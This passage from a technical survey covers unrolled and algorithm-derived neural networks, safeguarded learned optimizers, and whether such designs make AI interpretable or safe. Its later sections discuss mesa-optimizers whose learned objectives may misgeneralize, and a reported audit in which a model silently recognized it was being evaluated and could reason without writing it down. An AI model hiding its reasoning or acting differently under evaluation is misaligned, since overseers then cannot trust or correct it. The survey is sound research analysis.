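This can be consistent with Yu and colleagues' finding that training improved both compression and sparsity, because their measurements leave out R. If training lowers Rᶜ by 10 and R by 15, the compression term improves while the full measure gets worse by 5. The networks also learned from different images, and the two groups emphasize different comparisons. A trained network can have a higher measure than an untrained one at every layer, even if the measure falls from one layer to the next.

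The full measure is closer to the objective CRATE was derived from, and R is the term the derivation handles least directly. The ImageNet results come from a much larger and more varied data set. Neither set of measurements shows that trained layers steadily improve the complete objective. On CIFAR, training lowered the objective's value, which is understandable because the loss rewarded only correct classification.

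### The cost of following the derivation

To see how much the departures from the derivation matter, Hu and colleagues trained several versions with the same width, depth and training procedure:

| Version | Attention output | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRATE-C | Derived output matrix, added | 76.9% | 43.4% |
| CRATE-N | Derived output matrix, subtracted | 81.5% | 55.1% |
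| CRATE-Fix | Fixed random output matrix | 80.7% | Not reported |
| CRATE-Identity | No output matrix | 83.2% | Not reported |
| CRATE-T | Transposed output matrix | 85.5% | 60.6% |
| CRATE | Free output matrix W | 86.7% | 62.4% |

CRATE-N corrects the sign by subtracting the attention output. This raises accuracy by 4.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and almost 12 on CIFAR-100. Hu and colleagues think the improvement suggests that following the objective more faithfully helps. CRATE-N's update has the right direction but still only approximates the gradient.

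The other versions make that explanation less convincing. Replacing the derived output matrix with fixed random numbers helped almost as much as correcting the sign, and removing the matrix helped more. Transposing it helped even more, although nothing in the objective justifies doing so. The literal derivation may therefore perform badly because adding its particular output is harmful, and many other outputs avoid the problem.

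The most faithful version scored 5.2 points below the CRATE used in practice on CIFAR-10 and 7.3 points below it on CIFAR-100. Part of the gap could come from model size, since W increases the number of parameters from 3.9 million to 5.7 million. But CRATE-T, which abandons the derivation without adding parameters, comes within 1.2 points of CRATE on CIFAR-10, recovering most of the accuracy lost by following the derivation.

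These networks were small and lacked the techniques needed for the best accuracy. The results do not show how much accuracy would be lost on ImageNet, or whether a different approximation of the gradient could have the right direction and still give high accuracy.

### A useful measure of generalization

The objective can still be informative about a network that does not optimize it. Hu and colleagues trained 64 networks on CIFAR-10, using four versions of CRATE and varying the width, batch size, learning rate and amount of dropout (randomly switching off parts of a network during training). They stopped training each network at the same training loss and recorded how much higher its loss was on new images.

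They then compared this gap with the measure above, averaged over all layers, using Kendall's rank correlation. This is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. For networks of width 384 it was 0.445, the highest of the 23 measures they tested, which means that in about 72% of pairs of networks, the one with the better value of the objective also had the smaller gap. For networks of width 768 the correlation was 0.407, again the highest.

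Much of the agreement at the smaller width came from differences between the versions of CRATE. The correlation was 0.714 when only the version changed and slightly negative when only the batch size changed. Hu and colleagues say they aim to understand a causal relationship, but another difference between the versions could affect both the measure and the gap.

Adding the measure to the training loss is a more direct test. Applying it to the last layer raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 76.87% to 77.61% for CRATE-C, but only from 86.67% to 86.79% for CRATE. The gain for CRATE is so small that it could be chance variation between training runs. Applying it to a randomly chosen layer at each step lowered the accuracy of all four versions, with CRATE falling to 85.36%. The objective seems to work better as an indicator of which networks generalize than as a training target for every layer.

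Hu and colleagues limit their conclusion to the CRATE family. The measure requires one set of subspaces per layer. An ordinary transformer has separate matrices for computing similarities and values, so it is unclear which should define the subspaces.

### Later versions

Work from 2026 still builds on the derivation. *Interpretable and Sparse Linear Attention with Decoupled Membership-Subspace Modeling via MCR2 Objective* (2026) equates CRATE's attention output with the gradient of the compression term. If that were exact, gradient descent would have to subtract the output, as CRATE-N does, but CRATE adds it. *Epistemic Compression* (2026) recommends CRATE for high-stakes uses, partly because it is interpretable.

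*Attention-Only White-Box Transformer via LeJEPA-Based Self-Supervised Pretraining* (2026) moves the R term into the training loss, so the layers only have to compress and sparsify. The loss then directly encourages the tokens to stay spread out, which CRATE's classification loss does not. As in CRATE, the compression step replaces the exact gradient with an approximation.

Buchanan and colleagues also justify the attention step as a way to remove noise. They model each token as a signal in one subspace plus weaker noise in the others. For a network with only attention steps and a slightly modified softmax, they prove that every layer increases the signal-to-noise ratio by the same factor. The theorem covers the step with the missing term, Z plus attention, and assumes that the subspaces are perpendicular and match the data.

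This result is compatible with a rise in the compression term Rᶜ. In the theorem's setting, attention enlarges the signal and leaves the noise unchanged. Suppose a token has a signal of 1 in one direction and noise of 0.5 in another. If a layer raises the signal to 1.1, the signal-to-noise ratio improves from 2 to 2.2, but with γ = 1, Rᶜ rises from 0.46 to 0.51. The step can therefore denoise the tokens without lowering the objective it was derived from. In practice, an attention-only network of this kind reached 71.7% on ImageNet, close to the 72.4% of a vision transformer with the same number of parameters.

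The textbook's Token Statistics Transformer comes closer to the original aim. Its derivation replaces the compression term with an upper bound whose gradient needs no matrix inverse. The layer then subtracts the exact gradient of that bound, computed with the assignment of tokens to subspaces held fixed. In the one-number example, this moves the token from 0.5 to 0.46, the same as the exact step on Rᶜ. The layer no longer compares pairs of tokens, so its compute grows in proportion to the number of tokens, but it looks much less like the attention that CRATE was meant to explain.

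## Networks that are forced to keep a property of the algorithm

CRATE's training did not require its layers to improve the objective they were derived from. Engineers can make a trained network keep some property of its source algorithm by adding the property to the training problem, restricting the weights so that training cannot remove it, or checking each step while the network runs. These guarantees cover different inputs, and each preserves only part of what the algorithm does.

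### Descent as a condition of training

In *Robust Stochastically-Descending Unrolled Networks* (2023), Hadou, NaderiAlizadeh and Ribeiro train a network to reach the right answer at its last layer, subject to a condition on every layer. One version of the condition requires the gradient of the source objective f to shrink:

E‖∇f(yₗ)‖ ≤ (1 − ε) E‖∇f(yₗ₋₁)‖

Here yₗ is the output of layer l, E is an average over inputs and starting points, and ε is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. The other version replaces the size of the gradient with the distance to the known solution. Training adds each layer's violation to the loss, multiplied by a weight that grows while the layer violates its condition and shrinks once the layer meets it.

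During training, Hadou and colleagues also add random noise to the input of each layer, with less noise in later layers. Each layer then has to make progress from a range of states near the previous layer's output, not just from that exact output. The trained network runs without the noise.

The condition applies to averages. Suppose two inputs enter a layer at distance 1 from their solutions and leave at distances 0.2 and 1.5. The average distance falls from 1 to 0.85, which satisfies the condition with ε = 0.05, even though the second input is now further from its solution.

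Training can also miss the condition slightly, because it sees only a finite sample. Let ζ be the remaining error from the finite sample, δ the probability that a layer misses its condition by more than ζ, and M the largest possible gradient norm. Hadou and colleagues prove that as the number of layers grows, the smallest gradient norm reached so far falls, on average, to at most

(1/ε) ( ζ + δM/(1 − δ) )

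This bound can be very loose. Their experiments used ε = 0.05, which multiplies the bracket by 20. If δ were also 0.05, the bound would exceed M even with unlimited training data, so it would guarantee nothing. The required progress is also modest over a realistic depth, since ten reductions of 5% leave about 60% of the initial value.

For inputs from a different distribution, the bracket gains a term equal to 2M times the distance between the two distributions, so the guarantee weakens gradually as the inputs move away from the training data.

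### Ten layers with and without the condition

Hadou and colleagues tested the condition on a ten-layer LISTA network with free matrices. The inputs were greyscale CIFAR-10 images of 1,024 pixels, and the dictionary had 1,228 random columns. They ran ISTA for 10,000 iterations on each image to obtain the Lasso solutions. They then required the average distance to these solutions to fall by 5% per layer.

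Networks trained with and without the condition ended equally close to the solution, but their intermediate layers behaved differently. In ordinary LISTA, the distance to the solution and the Lasso objective hardly changed across the intermediate layers, and the distance then dropped to about zero at the last layer. In constrained LISTA, both fell gradually. When Hadou and colleagues exempted only the first layer from the condition, that layer moved away from the solution and raised the objective, while the others descended.

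Two forms of staged training gave the same flat curves as ordinary LISTA, so training the layers one after another does not reliably produce steady progress. The intermediate layers may still have been doing useful work, because unconstrained matrices let a layer hold a useful code in different coordinates.

The test on altered inputs doesn't depend on how one interprets the intermediate states. Hadou and colleagues added noise to the test images and computed the new Lasso solutions with ISTA. The error of constrained LISTA grew slowly with the noise. The other networks had larger errors at every noise level, and the gap widened as the noise increased. Training ordinary LISTA with noise between its layers, but without the descent condition, helped little on altered images, so the condition itself is probably the source of the robustness.

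A similar effect appeared in a five-layer network that fills in a missing square at the centre of a face photograph. Each layer uses a generative model to convert its image into a code, and smaller codes correspond to more plausible images. The images improved at about the same rate from layer to layer with and without the conditions, but the size of the code fell steadily only in the constrained network and fluctuated in the other. When the input image was noisy, the unconstrained network's results deteriorated faster.

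Neither experiment shows a loss of final accuracy on ordinary inputs. The main drawback is that training has to evaluate a condition at every layer and, for the distance version, needs the exact solutions. Constrained LISTA also uses ten layers to do what Hadou and colleagues think ordinary LISTA could do in two. Requiring descent at every layer can rule out faster methods such as Chebyshev steps.

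### Descent and ascent in constrained problems

Many practical problems have constraints. One example is minimizing ½x² subject to x ≥ 1. Dual ascent, a standard method, gives the constraint a weight λ and minimizes the Lagrangian, ½x² + λ(1 − x). For a fixed λ, the minimizer is x = λ. If x is below 1, the method raises λ by a multiple of the shortfall, 1 − x. If that multiple is 0.5, λ goes from 0 to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, and the shortfall halves each time.

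*Unrolled Neural Networks for Constrained Optimization* (Hadou and Ribeiro, 2026) replaces both parts of dual ascent with neural networks. One network has four layers and minimizes the Lagrangian for given multipliers. The other has 16 layers and adjusts the multipliers, calling the first network at every layer. The weight test doesn't apply because the layers do not contain the formulas of dual ascent. Instead, training conditions link the networks to the algorithm. On average, each layer of the first network must halve the gradient of the Lagrangian, and each layer of the second must halve the constraint violation.

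The main experiment used problems with a quadratic objective, 1,000 variables and 812 limits. Hadou and Ribeiro compared the networks with identical ones trained without the conditions, and with the conventional solver OSQP, which they stopped after the same running time:

| Average over 100 new problems | With conditions | Without conditions | OSQP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean violation of the limits | 0.024% | 0.553% | 0.059% |
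| Largest violation | 1.40% | 11.97% | 2.49% |
| Gap to the best objective value | 4.28% | 3.30% | 0.39% |

The conditions cut the mean violation by a factor of 23 but left the objective value slightly further from the optimum. OSQP came much closer to the optimal value, but its violations were somewhat larger. The networks' speed advantage appears on larger problems. With 10,000 variables, ten times as many as in training, they took 498 milliseconds, while OSQP took 8,132 milliseconds to reach the same accuracy.

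Because the conditions require a halving at each layer, the bound for this method multiplies its error terms by 2 instead of 20. The bound also assumes a strongly convex objective, meaning one that curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. Hadou and Ribeiro state that their guarantees hold on average over the distribution of problems, not for every problem, so a user who needs a particular answer to stay within its limits still has to check it.

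### Weights that always give one fixed point

Restricting the weights can guarantee a property for every input. Ordinary deep equilibrium models may have no fixed point, or may stop far from it. Winston and Kolter (2020), in *Monotone operator equilibrium networks*, designed a layer that always has exactly one:

z = ReLU(Wz + Ux + b), with W = (1 − m)I − AᵀA + B − Bᵀ

ReLU sets negative entries to zero. Training can set A and B to any matrices, while the designer fixes m, the margin, at a positive value.

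When the state is a single number, B − Bᵀ vanishes and the weight is w = 1 − m − a², which is always below 1. As z increases, z − ReLU(wz + x) rises with slope 1 or 1 − w. Both slopes are positive, so the expression is zero at exactly one z.

Finding that point still takes a suitable solver. With w = −5 and x = 1, the fixed point is 1/6, but feeding the layer's output back into it from zero gives 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on for ever. The update

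z ← ReLU( z − α(z − wz − x) )

has the same fixed point, and with α = 1/6 it gets there in one step. It converges for any positive α below 1/3. In general the largest safe α depends on the margin and on the size of I − W, so the guarantee belongs to the layer together with its solver.

The guarantee also applies to the exact weights, but W changes when they are rounded to a few bits each, as is often done on small devices. In *Quantization Robustness of Monotone Operator Equilibrium Networks*, Li, Leong and Chaffey (2026) prove that the rounded network still has a unique fixed point if the spectral norm of the change in W (the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector) is smaller than the margin. If r is the ratio of this norm to the margin, the fixed point moves by at most r/(1 − r) of its original size.

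A network trained on images of handwritten digits had a margin of 0.227. Rounding to 8 bits changed W by 0.035, so the fixed point could move by at most 18%, and it actually moved much less. The solver converged with 5 or more bits but diverged with 3 or 4. Including the rounding in training restored provable convergence at 4 bits. Compressing a network after training can therefore remove a property that training itself could not, although Li and colleagues' check would flag the risk.

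Restricted weights can also make a network less capable for its size. In a CIFAR-10 comparison by McCallum and colleagues, a monotone network with 854,000 parameters reached 82.0% accuracy, while an ordinary DEQ with 170,000 parameters reached 82.2%. The architectures also differ in other ways, so the restriction may not be the only cause.

### How much contraction costs

A stronger restriction requires the layer to be a contraction, meaning that it multiplies the distance between any two states by at most a constant L < 1. Repeating the layer then converges from every starting state, without a special solver.

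Sato built such a model by modifying each part of an existing equilibrium network for images and multiplying the resulting bounds. The largest obstacle was the normalization step, which divides by the spread of the values. That spread can be almost zero, so the division can stretch distances enormously. Sato's version only subtracts the mean. The model also reduces the slope of the activation function, limits the size of the convolution weights after every training step, and replaces sums of old and new states with weighted averages.

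The bound on L is adjustable, which makes the cost visible. All the models in this comparison on CIFAR-10 had about 10 million parameters:

| Model | Bound on L | Accuracy | Solver iterations at test time | Training speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 93.23% | 18.0 | 1 |
| Modified | 14.43 | 93.73% | 15.5 | 1.28 times as fast |
| Modified | 1.0 | 91.44% | 4.8 | 3.33 times as fast |
| Modified | 0.03 | 90.47% | 2.0 | 4.75 times as fast |

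Only the model in the bottom row is clearly within the guarantee. It is the fastest, but it misclassifies about 40% more images than the ordinary model (9.53% compared with 6.77%). The most accurate model has a bound far above 1 and no guarantee.

I suspect the fastest model hardly uses its equilibrium. When L is at most 0.03, each pass through the layer changes the state by at most 3% as much as the pass before it. Nearly all of the change therefore happens in the first pass, and the network behaves much like an ordinary one that applies the layer once.

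The bound is also cautious. When Sato removed only the limit on the convolution weights from the model with a bound of 1.0, accuracy rose to 91.94% and training became slightly faster, which the theory had not predicted. The solver still converged quickly on the inputs tested, but there was no proof that it would on others.

A unique fixed point prevents one of the failures of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, whose answer could depend on its starting state, but it doesn't make the answer correct. If a monotone or contractive network's only fixed point is the wrong answer, every valid solver will reach it from every starting state. The restriction on the weights contains no information about the task, so only training can put the fixed point in the right place, and training uses only the examples it is given.

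### Exact gradients without convergence

Reversible equilibrium models also have a guarantee that holds for all weights, but it concerns training and not convergence. McCallum and colleagues keep two copies of the state, y and z, and update them in turn:

y′ = (1 − β)y + βf(z)

z′ = (1 − β)z + βf(y′)

Here f is the layer, and β sets how far each update moves. Training can recover z from y′ and z′ as (z′ − βf(y′))/(1 − β), and then y in the same way. It uses these recovered values to compute the exact gradient.

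The reverse formula works even if the iteration diverges. For example, f(z) = 2z + 1 has the fixed point −1. With β = 0.5 and a start at y = z = 0, one update gives y′ = 0.5 and z′ = 1, and further updates move away from −1 without limit. The reverse formula gives z = (1 − 0.5 × 2)/0.5 = 0, the correct earlier value.

McCallum and colleagues prove convergence to a unique fixed point only when f is a contraction and β is small enough, and their architecture doesn't enforce contraction. Leaving out that constraint may help accuracy. Their model with 10 million parameters reached 94.4% on CIFAR-10 with an average of 8 evaluations of the layer. Dividing by 1 − β magnifies rounding errors, so they use 64-bit arithmetic for the solver's additions and subtractions and keep β between 0.5 and 0.9.

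### Checking a step before taking it

A check at run time can give a guarantee for the particular input that the network is processing. The simplest example, Oracle-ISTA by Ablin and colleagues, involves no training. It first tries a longer step than ISTA's, with the length computed from only the columns that the current code uses. If the new code uses no additional columns, Oracle-ISTA keeps it. Otherwise, it takes an ordinary ISTA step instead.

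In the two-column example, where the solution is (0.9, 0), suppose the current code is (0.5, 0). With only the first column in use, the longer step has length 1 and leads to (0.9, 0.2). This code also uses the second column, so the check fails and an ISTA step leads to (0.75, 0.125) instead. The rejected code would also have lowered the Lasso objective, from 0.175 to 0.123, but the ISTA step lowers it further, to 0.108. If the current code is (0.887, 0), the longer step passes the check and reaches the solution.

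Oracle-ISTA never raises the Lasso objective, whether or not a step passes the check. This guarantee holds for each input and requires no training data. If the Lasso solution is unique, the method converges to it, and after some point every step passes the check. However, each new set of columns requires another eigenvalue calculation, which is slow for large dictionaries. Step-LISTA avoids this calculation but also drops the check, so it does not guarantee descent on each input.

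### Safeguarding a learned optimizer

*Safeguarded Learned Convex Optimization* (Heaton, Chen and colleagues, 2020) applies the same idea to almost any learned update for a convex problem. Such a safeguard is useful because most learned optimizers have no guarantees on new data (*Data-Driven Performance Guarantees for Classical and Learned Optimizers*, 2024).

The method needs a conventional update T, such as an ISTA step, whose fixed points are exactly the solutions. At each iteration the learned update proposes a state y, and the safeguard accepts it if

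‖y − T(y)‖ ≤ αμ

The left side is the distance one conventional step would move y, and this distance is zero at a solution. The number α is below 1 (0.99 in the main example), and μ is a reference value computed from earlier iterations. If the proposal fails, the method discards it and applies T to the current state.

The choice of μ determines how strict the check is. Heaton and colleagues note that very good learned methods sometimes get worse for a few steps before reaching a better result, so they let μ fall more slowly than the residual. Suppose the residual starts at 1 and the learned update proposes states with residuals of 0.2 and then 0.5. The safeguard rejects the second proposal if μ is always the last accepted residual, but accepts both if μ instead falls by 10% after each success.

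Heaton and colleagues prove that the distance to the set of solutions goes to zero for every problem that meets their conditions, however badly the learned update performs. If the safeguard accepts infinitely many proposals, μ goes to zero, which makes the residual go to zero too. If it accepts only finitely many, the method eventually becomes the conventional algorithm, which converges. After the last trained layer, the method can continue with the conventional update for as long as the user wants.

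In Heaton and colleagues' experiment with ALISTA, the safeguard rarely had to act. On inputs from a distribution the network had not seen in training, it used the fallback only at iterations 2, 7 and 12. The theorem doesn't guarantee that rejections will be rare or that the method will be fast. If the safeguard rejected every proposal, the method would be slower than the conventional algorithm because it would also compute the rejected proposals. Each check also requires applying T to the proposal, and the engineer has to choose a rule for μ, for which they suggest using a validation set.

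*A Simple Guard for Learned Optimizers* proposes a guard that computes both the learned and the conventional update and keeps the one with the lower loss. The guard helps because learned optimizers often make fast progress at first and then stall, while conventional ones continue to improve.

Unlike a restriction on the weights, Heaton and colleagues' safeguard also determines what the method converges to, because the fixed points of T are the solutions of the source problem. ALISTA alone cannot settle at the Lasso solution, but with ISTA steps as its safeguard it must approach that solution if it runs long enough. This is a disadvantage when the source objective is only a stand-in for the real task. In the two-column example, a network trained on true codes might correctly output (1, 0). An ISTA step would move that code by 0.0625. Once αμ fell below this value, the safeguard would reject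 any further update that left the code at (1, 0), and the run would eventually approach the Lasso solution, (0.9, 0).

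## What this implies for building in interpretability or safety

A safeguard can make a network approach the solution of a chosen optimization problem. People who want an interpretable or safe AI system usually want more. They hope to know from the architecture what the trained network will do in situations that nobody has tested. The argument that an algorithm-based design can provide this has four premises:

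1. The layers encode a known algorithm.
2. Training preserves that algorithm.
3. Knowing the algorithm tells us what the network pursues, meaning the objective that its outputs optimize.
4. Knowing the objective limits how the network can behave.

The conclusion needs all four to hold for the same network, and most of the networks examined so far fail at least one.

### The premises against the cases

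Unrolled layers usually start out as steps of their source algorithm, but designers should still check that they do. In CRATE, approximations in the derivation can make an attention step raise the term it was meant to lower, even before training.

Whether training preserves the algorithm depends on the training target. LISTA must end in ISTA steps if it converges to the Lasso solution on every input, but it doesn't have to if it converges to the true codes. Designers can remove the uncertainty by training only the step sizes, but then they give up most of what training could improve.

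When a network's energy is learned, knowing which algorithm the network runs isn't enough to infer its objective. Every layer takes an exact gradient step on a known function, but the network's output doesn't minimize that function.

When the first three premises hold, the objective can limit behaviour. A Lasso solution can't have a higher objective value than the zero code, whose value is ½‖x‖². The penalty term must therefore be at most ½‖x‖², so the absolute values of the code's entries add up to at most ‖x‖²/(2λ). For an input with norm 1 and λ = 0.1, that limit is 5. The general bound holds for every input and for any dictionary that training might produce. But it restricts only the size of the code, and a later layer can do anything with a small code. A useful safety property would have to follow from the objective in the same way, and most properties people care about, such as never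 helping with a cyberattack, have no such derivation.

### How much the learned parts can hide

An extreme design shows how little an intact algorithm can tell us. Let g be any neural network, and let the energy be

E(z) = ½‖z − g(x)‖²

The gradient is z − g(x), so one gradient step of size 1 from any starting point reaches the exact minimum, g(x), and further steps change nothing. With this energy as the source objective, the network passes the weight, descent, solution and continuation tests on every input. But its output can be any function that g can compute, including one that behaves well on the training data and badly elsewhere.

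Real designs lie between this one and plain ISTA. In Total Deep Variation, the regularizer is a convolutional network. A learned dictionary is easier to inspect, but someone still has to work out what each column represents. The encoder and decoder around a solver can also do the whole task without the solver, as in Singh's small equilibrium models. The algorithm explains how a network combines its learned parts, but those parts may need as much interpretation as an ordinary network.

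### Hard-coded search and learned optimizers

Explicit optimization also matters to safety research because training might produce a network that itself searches for outputs that score well on an internal objective. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) calls such a network a mesa-optimizer and its internal objective the mesa-objective. Training selects networks by their outputs, so a mesa-objective might agree with the training objective only on the data seen so far. In one of the paper's examples, an agent learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red. It may have learned to reach doors or to reach red things, and nobody can tell which until it meets a blue door.

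One remedy they mention is to build the search into the architecture and let training supply only the objective. Their example is Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible moves in a game. If the built-in search is strong, a learned search would add less, so training might be less likely to produce one. They raise this as a possibility in a single paragraph and report no experiment testing it.

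Their own toy model of why learned search arises doesn't directly support the remedy. Training has P units of optimization to spend across N different situations. A learned algorithm that performs x units of search in each situation costs f(x) units to find, so the total applied to each situation is

(P − f(x))/N + x

Suppose training has P = 100 units of optimization, and producing a model that does x units of search in each situation uses f(x) = 10x of them. The rest is divided equally among the situations. With 5 situations, the total optimization in each is 20 − x, which is highest with no learned search. With 20 situations, it is 5 + 0.5x, which is highest with as much learned search as possible. Diverse tasks therefore favour mesa-optimizers. Adding a fixed amount of built-in search to every situation raises the total equally for every x, so the best x doesn't change. Built-in search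 reduces the pull towards learned search only if further optimization becomes less valuable once there is enough of it. That is plausible for a task with an exact solution and less so for an open-ended one.

Even if the remedy works, training still determines the objective. In the one-number example of learned energies, two energies with very different minima gave exactly the same output after three gradient steps. Although the optimizer was hard-coded and fully known in both cases, the training outputs were not enough to tell the two objectives apart.

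### A solver inside a sequence model

Training can produce something like a mesa-optimizer that nobody designed. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to predict the next element of synthetic sequences generated by simple dynamical systems. A single layer of linear attention, which leaves out the softmax, learned to perform almost exactly one step of gradient descent on the squared error of a linear model fitted to the sequence so far. As sequences got longer, the prediction error of a standard seven-layer transformer fell in almost the same way as that of seven steps of a related algorithm.

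They then built the optimizer in. An attention layer computes a key k, a value v and a query q from each token. Their mesa-layer finds the matrix Φ that minimizes

½ Σ ‖v − Φk‖² + (1/2λ)‖Φ‖²

over the tokens so far, and outputs Φq. The keys are inputs to a regression, the values are its targets, and the query is a new input. If the keys are 1 and 2, the values are 2 and 4, and 1/λ is 0.1, then Φ is 10/5.1, or about 1.96. For a query of 3 the layer outputs 5.9, close to the 6 that the pattern suggests. Linear attention would output 30, because it adds up the products of keys and values without dividing by anything.

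A network with one ordinary attention layer and one mesa-layer predicted better than any other model in the study, including the seven-layer transformers, so the mesa-layer's explicit solver can replace several layers of learned optimization on these tasks. The ordinary layer still had to learn which tokens to pair as inputs and targets for the solver, so training determined which problem it solved.

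The first mesa-layer processed tokens one at a time, which made training slow. In *MesaNet*, von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025) replaced its solver with the conjugate gradient method, which solves the same kind of problem iteratively and can handle many tokens in parallel. They trained language models with up to a billion parameters. On text of the length used in training, the largest MesaNet matched a comparable transformer's average perplexity and beat the other recurrent models, except for a hybrid that also contained mesa-layers. It was worse than the transformer at recalling information from earlier in a text.

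The solver's behaviour is also reassuring. Training used 30 solver steps. Using fewer steps in every layer made predictions worse, especially late in a text, but stopping each solve once its error was small enough matched the 30-step results with about 9 steps on average. Unlike the learned-energy networks, the model therefore depends on how close the solver gets to a solution, not on a particular step count.

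The objectives are much harder to interpret. In every layer, the regression problems for roughly one or two attention heads (parallel copies of the attention calculation) became harder to solve as the text grew longer, while those for the other heads stayed easy. Von Oswald and colleagues say that training discovers the objectives but not the optimizers. If one head's values encoded the next word and another's encoded the previous speaker, both heads would solve their regressions exactly, and knowing that they did wouldn't reveal which head encoded what.

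These experiments measured prediction and benchmark performance, so they didn't test the suggestion that built-in search discourages learned search. A further optimizer could still develop in the ordinary trained networks between the MesaNet's solver layers. To test the suggestion directly, researchers could train matched models with and without the solver, then look for signs of optimization in the remaining layers. A good starting point would be the probes from the 2023 study, which are simple models used to look for an algorithm's intermediate results in a network's internal states.

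### Modules that do each other's work

Other designs are meant to make a network readable by naming its parts instead of deriving them from an algorithm. A neural module network turns a question into a small program and runs each step with its own trained module. To check the sentence "All the dogs are black", one module finds the dogs, another keeps only the black ones, and others count both groups and compare the totals.

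In *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020) tested whether a network's modules perform the operations they are named for. The network had to judge whether a sentence correctly describes a pair of photographs. They gave it the correct program for each sentence, and for 536 examples annotators drew boxes around the objects that each module should select. They scored faithfulness from 0 to 1 by how well the modules' selections agreed with these boxes. The highest possible score was 0.89, because the modules could only choose among boxes proposed by an object detector.

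| Version of the network | Accuracy | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible counting module | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Counting by adding up probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Counting that allows for overlapping boxes | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| The same, with unrelated words hidden from each module | 67.3% | 0.33 |
| The same, with pretrained find and filter modules | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| The same, with both changes | 68.7% | 0.47 |

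The most accurate version was by far the least faithful. Its counting module had access to the image features, so it could find and filter objects itself, and training put little pressure on the earlier modules to learn their intended functions. The language encoder caused a similar problem. Its representation of "car" in "red car" already contains information about the colour, so the find module can select only red cars, which makes the filter redundant. An unstructured model reached 71.7%, so the modular structure reduced accuracy by almost nothing when the modules weren't constrained to perform their intended functions.

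The fixes worked by restricting the network or by training modules on their own tasks, and even the best version reached only about half the ceiling. On questions about paragraphs of text, supervising some modules directly improved a faithfulness score from 11.2 to 6.5 (lower is better) without lowering the answer score, which went from 65.3 to 65.7. However, in networks trained without example programs, adding a module that reads the answer straight from the text raised the answer score from 60.8 to 63.5 but worsened faithfulness from 6.9 to 9.5.

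The evidence is mixed on whether faithful modules handle new questions better. With photographs, the least faithful network tended to generalize best to new kinds of program. With text, Subramanian and colleagues trained on questions about maximums and "greater than", then tested on minimums and "less than". Supervising the modules raised the test score from 32.3 to 78.3.

### Concepts that carry extra information

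Concept bottleneck models have named intermediate values. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) describes the standard form, in which an encoder predicts concepts chosen by people and a classifier predicts the label from those concepts alone. A bird classifier might first estimate whether the wings are red and the beak is long. A person can read the predicted concepts and correct any that are wrong.

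A predicted concept is usually a number between 0 and 1, so it can carry more information than a yes or no. Suppose two equally common species both have red wings, and "red wings" is the only concept. A classifier that uses the true concept can't tell the species apart, so its accuracy can't exceed 50%. But the encoder can output 0.9 for one species and 0.8 for the other. Both values mean "red wings", so the concept prediction is always correct, and a classifier with a threshold of 0.85 can still identify the species every time.

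This is called leakage. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines it as the accuracy a model gains over the best possible predictor that uses the true concepts. Here, that gain is 50 percentage points. Leakage also means that correcting the concept values can lower accuracy. If a person replaces both values with a definite 1, the classifier assigns every bird to the first species and accuracy falls to 50%.

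High concept accuracy therefore does not protect against this, as *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) also points out. Its test takes the few concepts whose true values correlate most weakly with the label, then trains one simple classifier on those true values and another on the predicted values. If the predicted values work better, they contain information about the label that the true values lack.

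Rounding each concept to 0 or 1 would close the leak in the bird example. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes this fix as an ad hoc bottleneck. The encoder could still reveal the second species by wrongly outputting 0 for red wings. Training on concept labels discourages such errors but doesn't rule them out. Concept embedding models replace each number with a list of numbers to recover lost accuracy, but a list can leak more information than a single number.

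Measurements from a single training run in *Measuring What Matters* (2026) agree. Its leakage score measures how much more information a predicted concept has about the label than the concept's true value does. The standard model scored 0.052, the concept embedding model 0.098 and a probabilistic version 0.108. A fourth design scored 0.002, but only because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) counts such bypasses as a source of leakage, which seems the better convention for anyone who wants the concepts to explain the answer.

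Module networks and concept models fail for the same reason that many unrolled networks drift from their algorithms. The loss rewards the final answer, so training can make an intermediate part compute anything the loss doesn't penalize, even if the designer gave that part a name or a textbook formula.

### The case for partial structure

Structured designs are still useful despite these failures, because they give researchers specific hypotheses that an experiment can confirm or reject. Subramanian and colleagues could measure faithfulness only because each module had a stated job, so the annotators knew where to draw their boxes. Hu and colleagues could find the sign error in CRATE because they had a formula to compare the layer with. Karan and colleagues could check their learned denoisers against the curve that message passing prescribes. With an ordinary network, researchers have to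 guess what a part might be doing before they can test it.

Fully explaining ordinary networks has also proved hard. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to break models down into interpretable components and describe how these interact, but Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that it has moved towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, according to Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Meanwhile, the need to see inside models has grown. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at working out answers without writing down its reasoning, so reading that reasoning may catch fewer problems.

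Special architectures compete with methods that work on existing models without changing their design. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one language model to describe another's internal state in words and a second to reconstruct the state from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model appeared to recognize, without saying so, that it was being evaluated. The method has the same weakness as a concept bottleneck, because the training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly require the text to be faithful, so it matters that the audit's findings were checked with independent methods.

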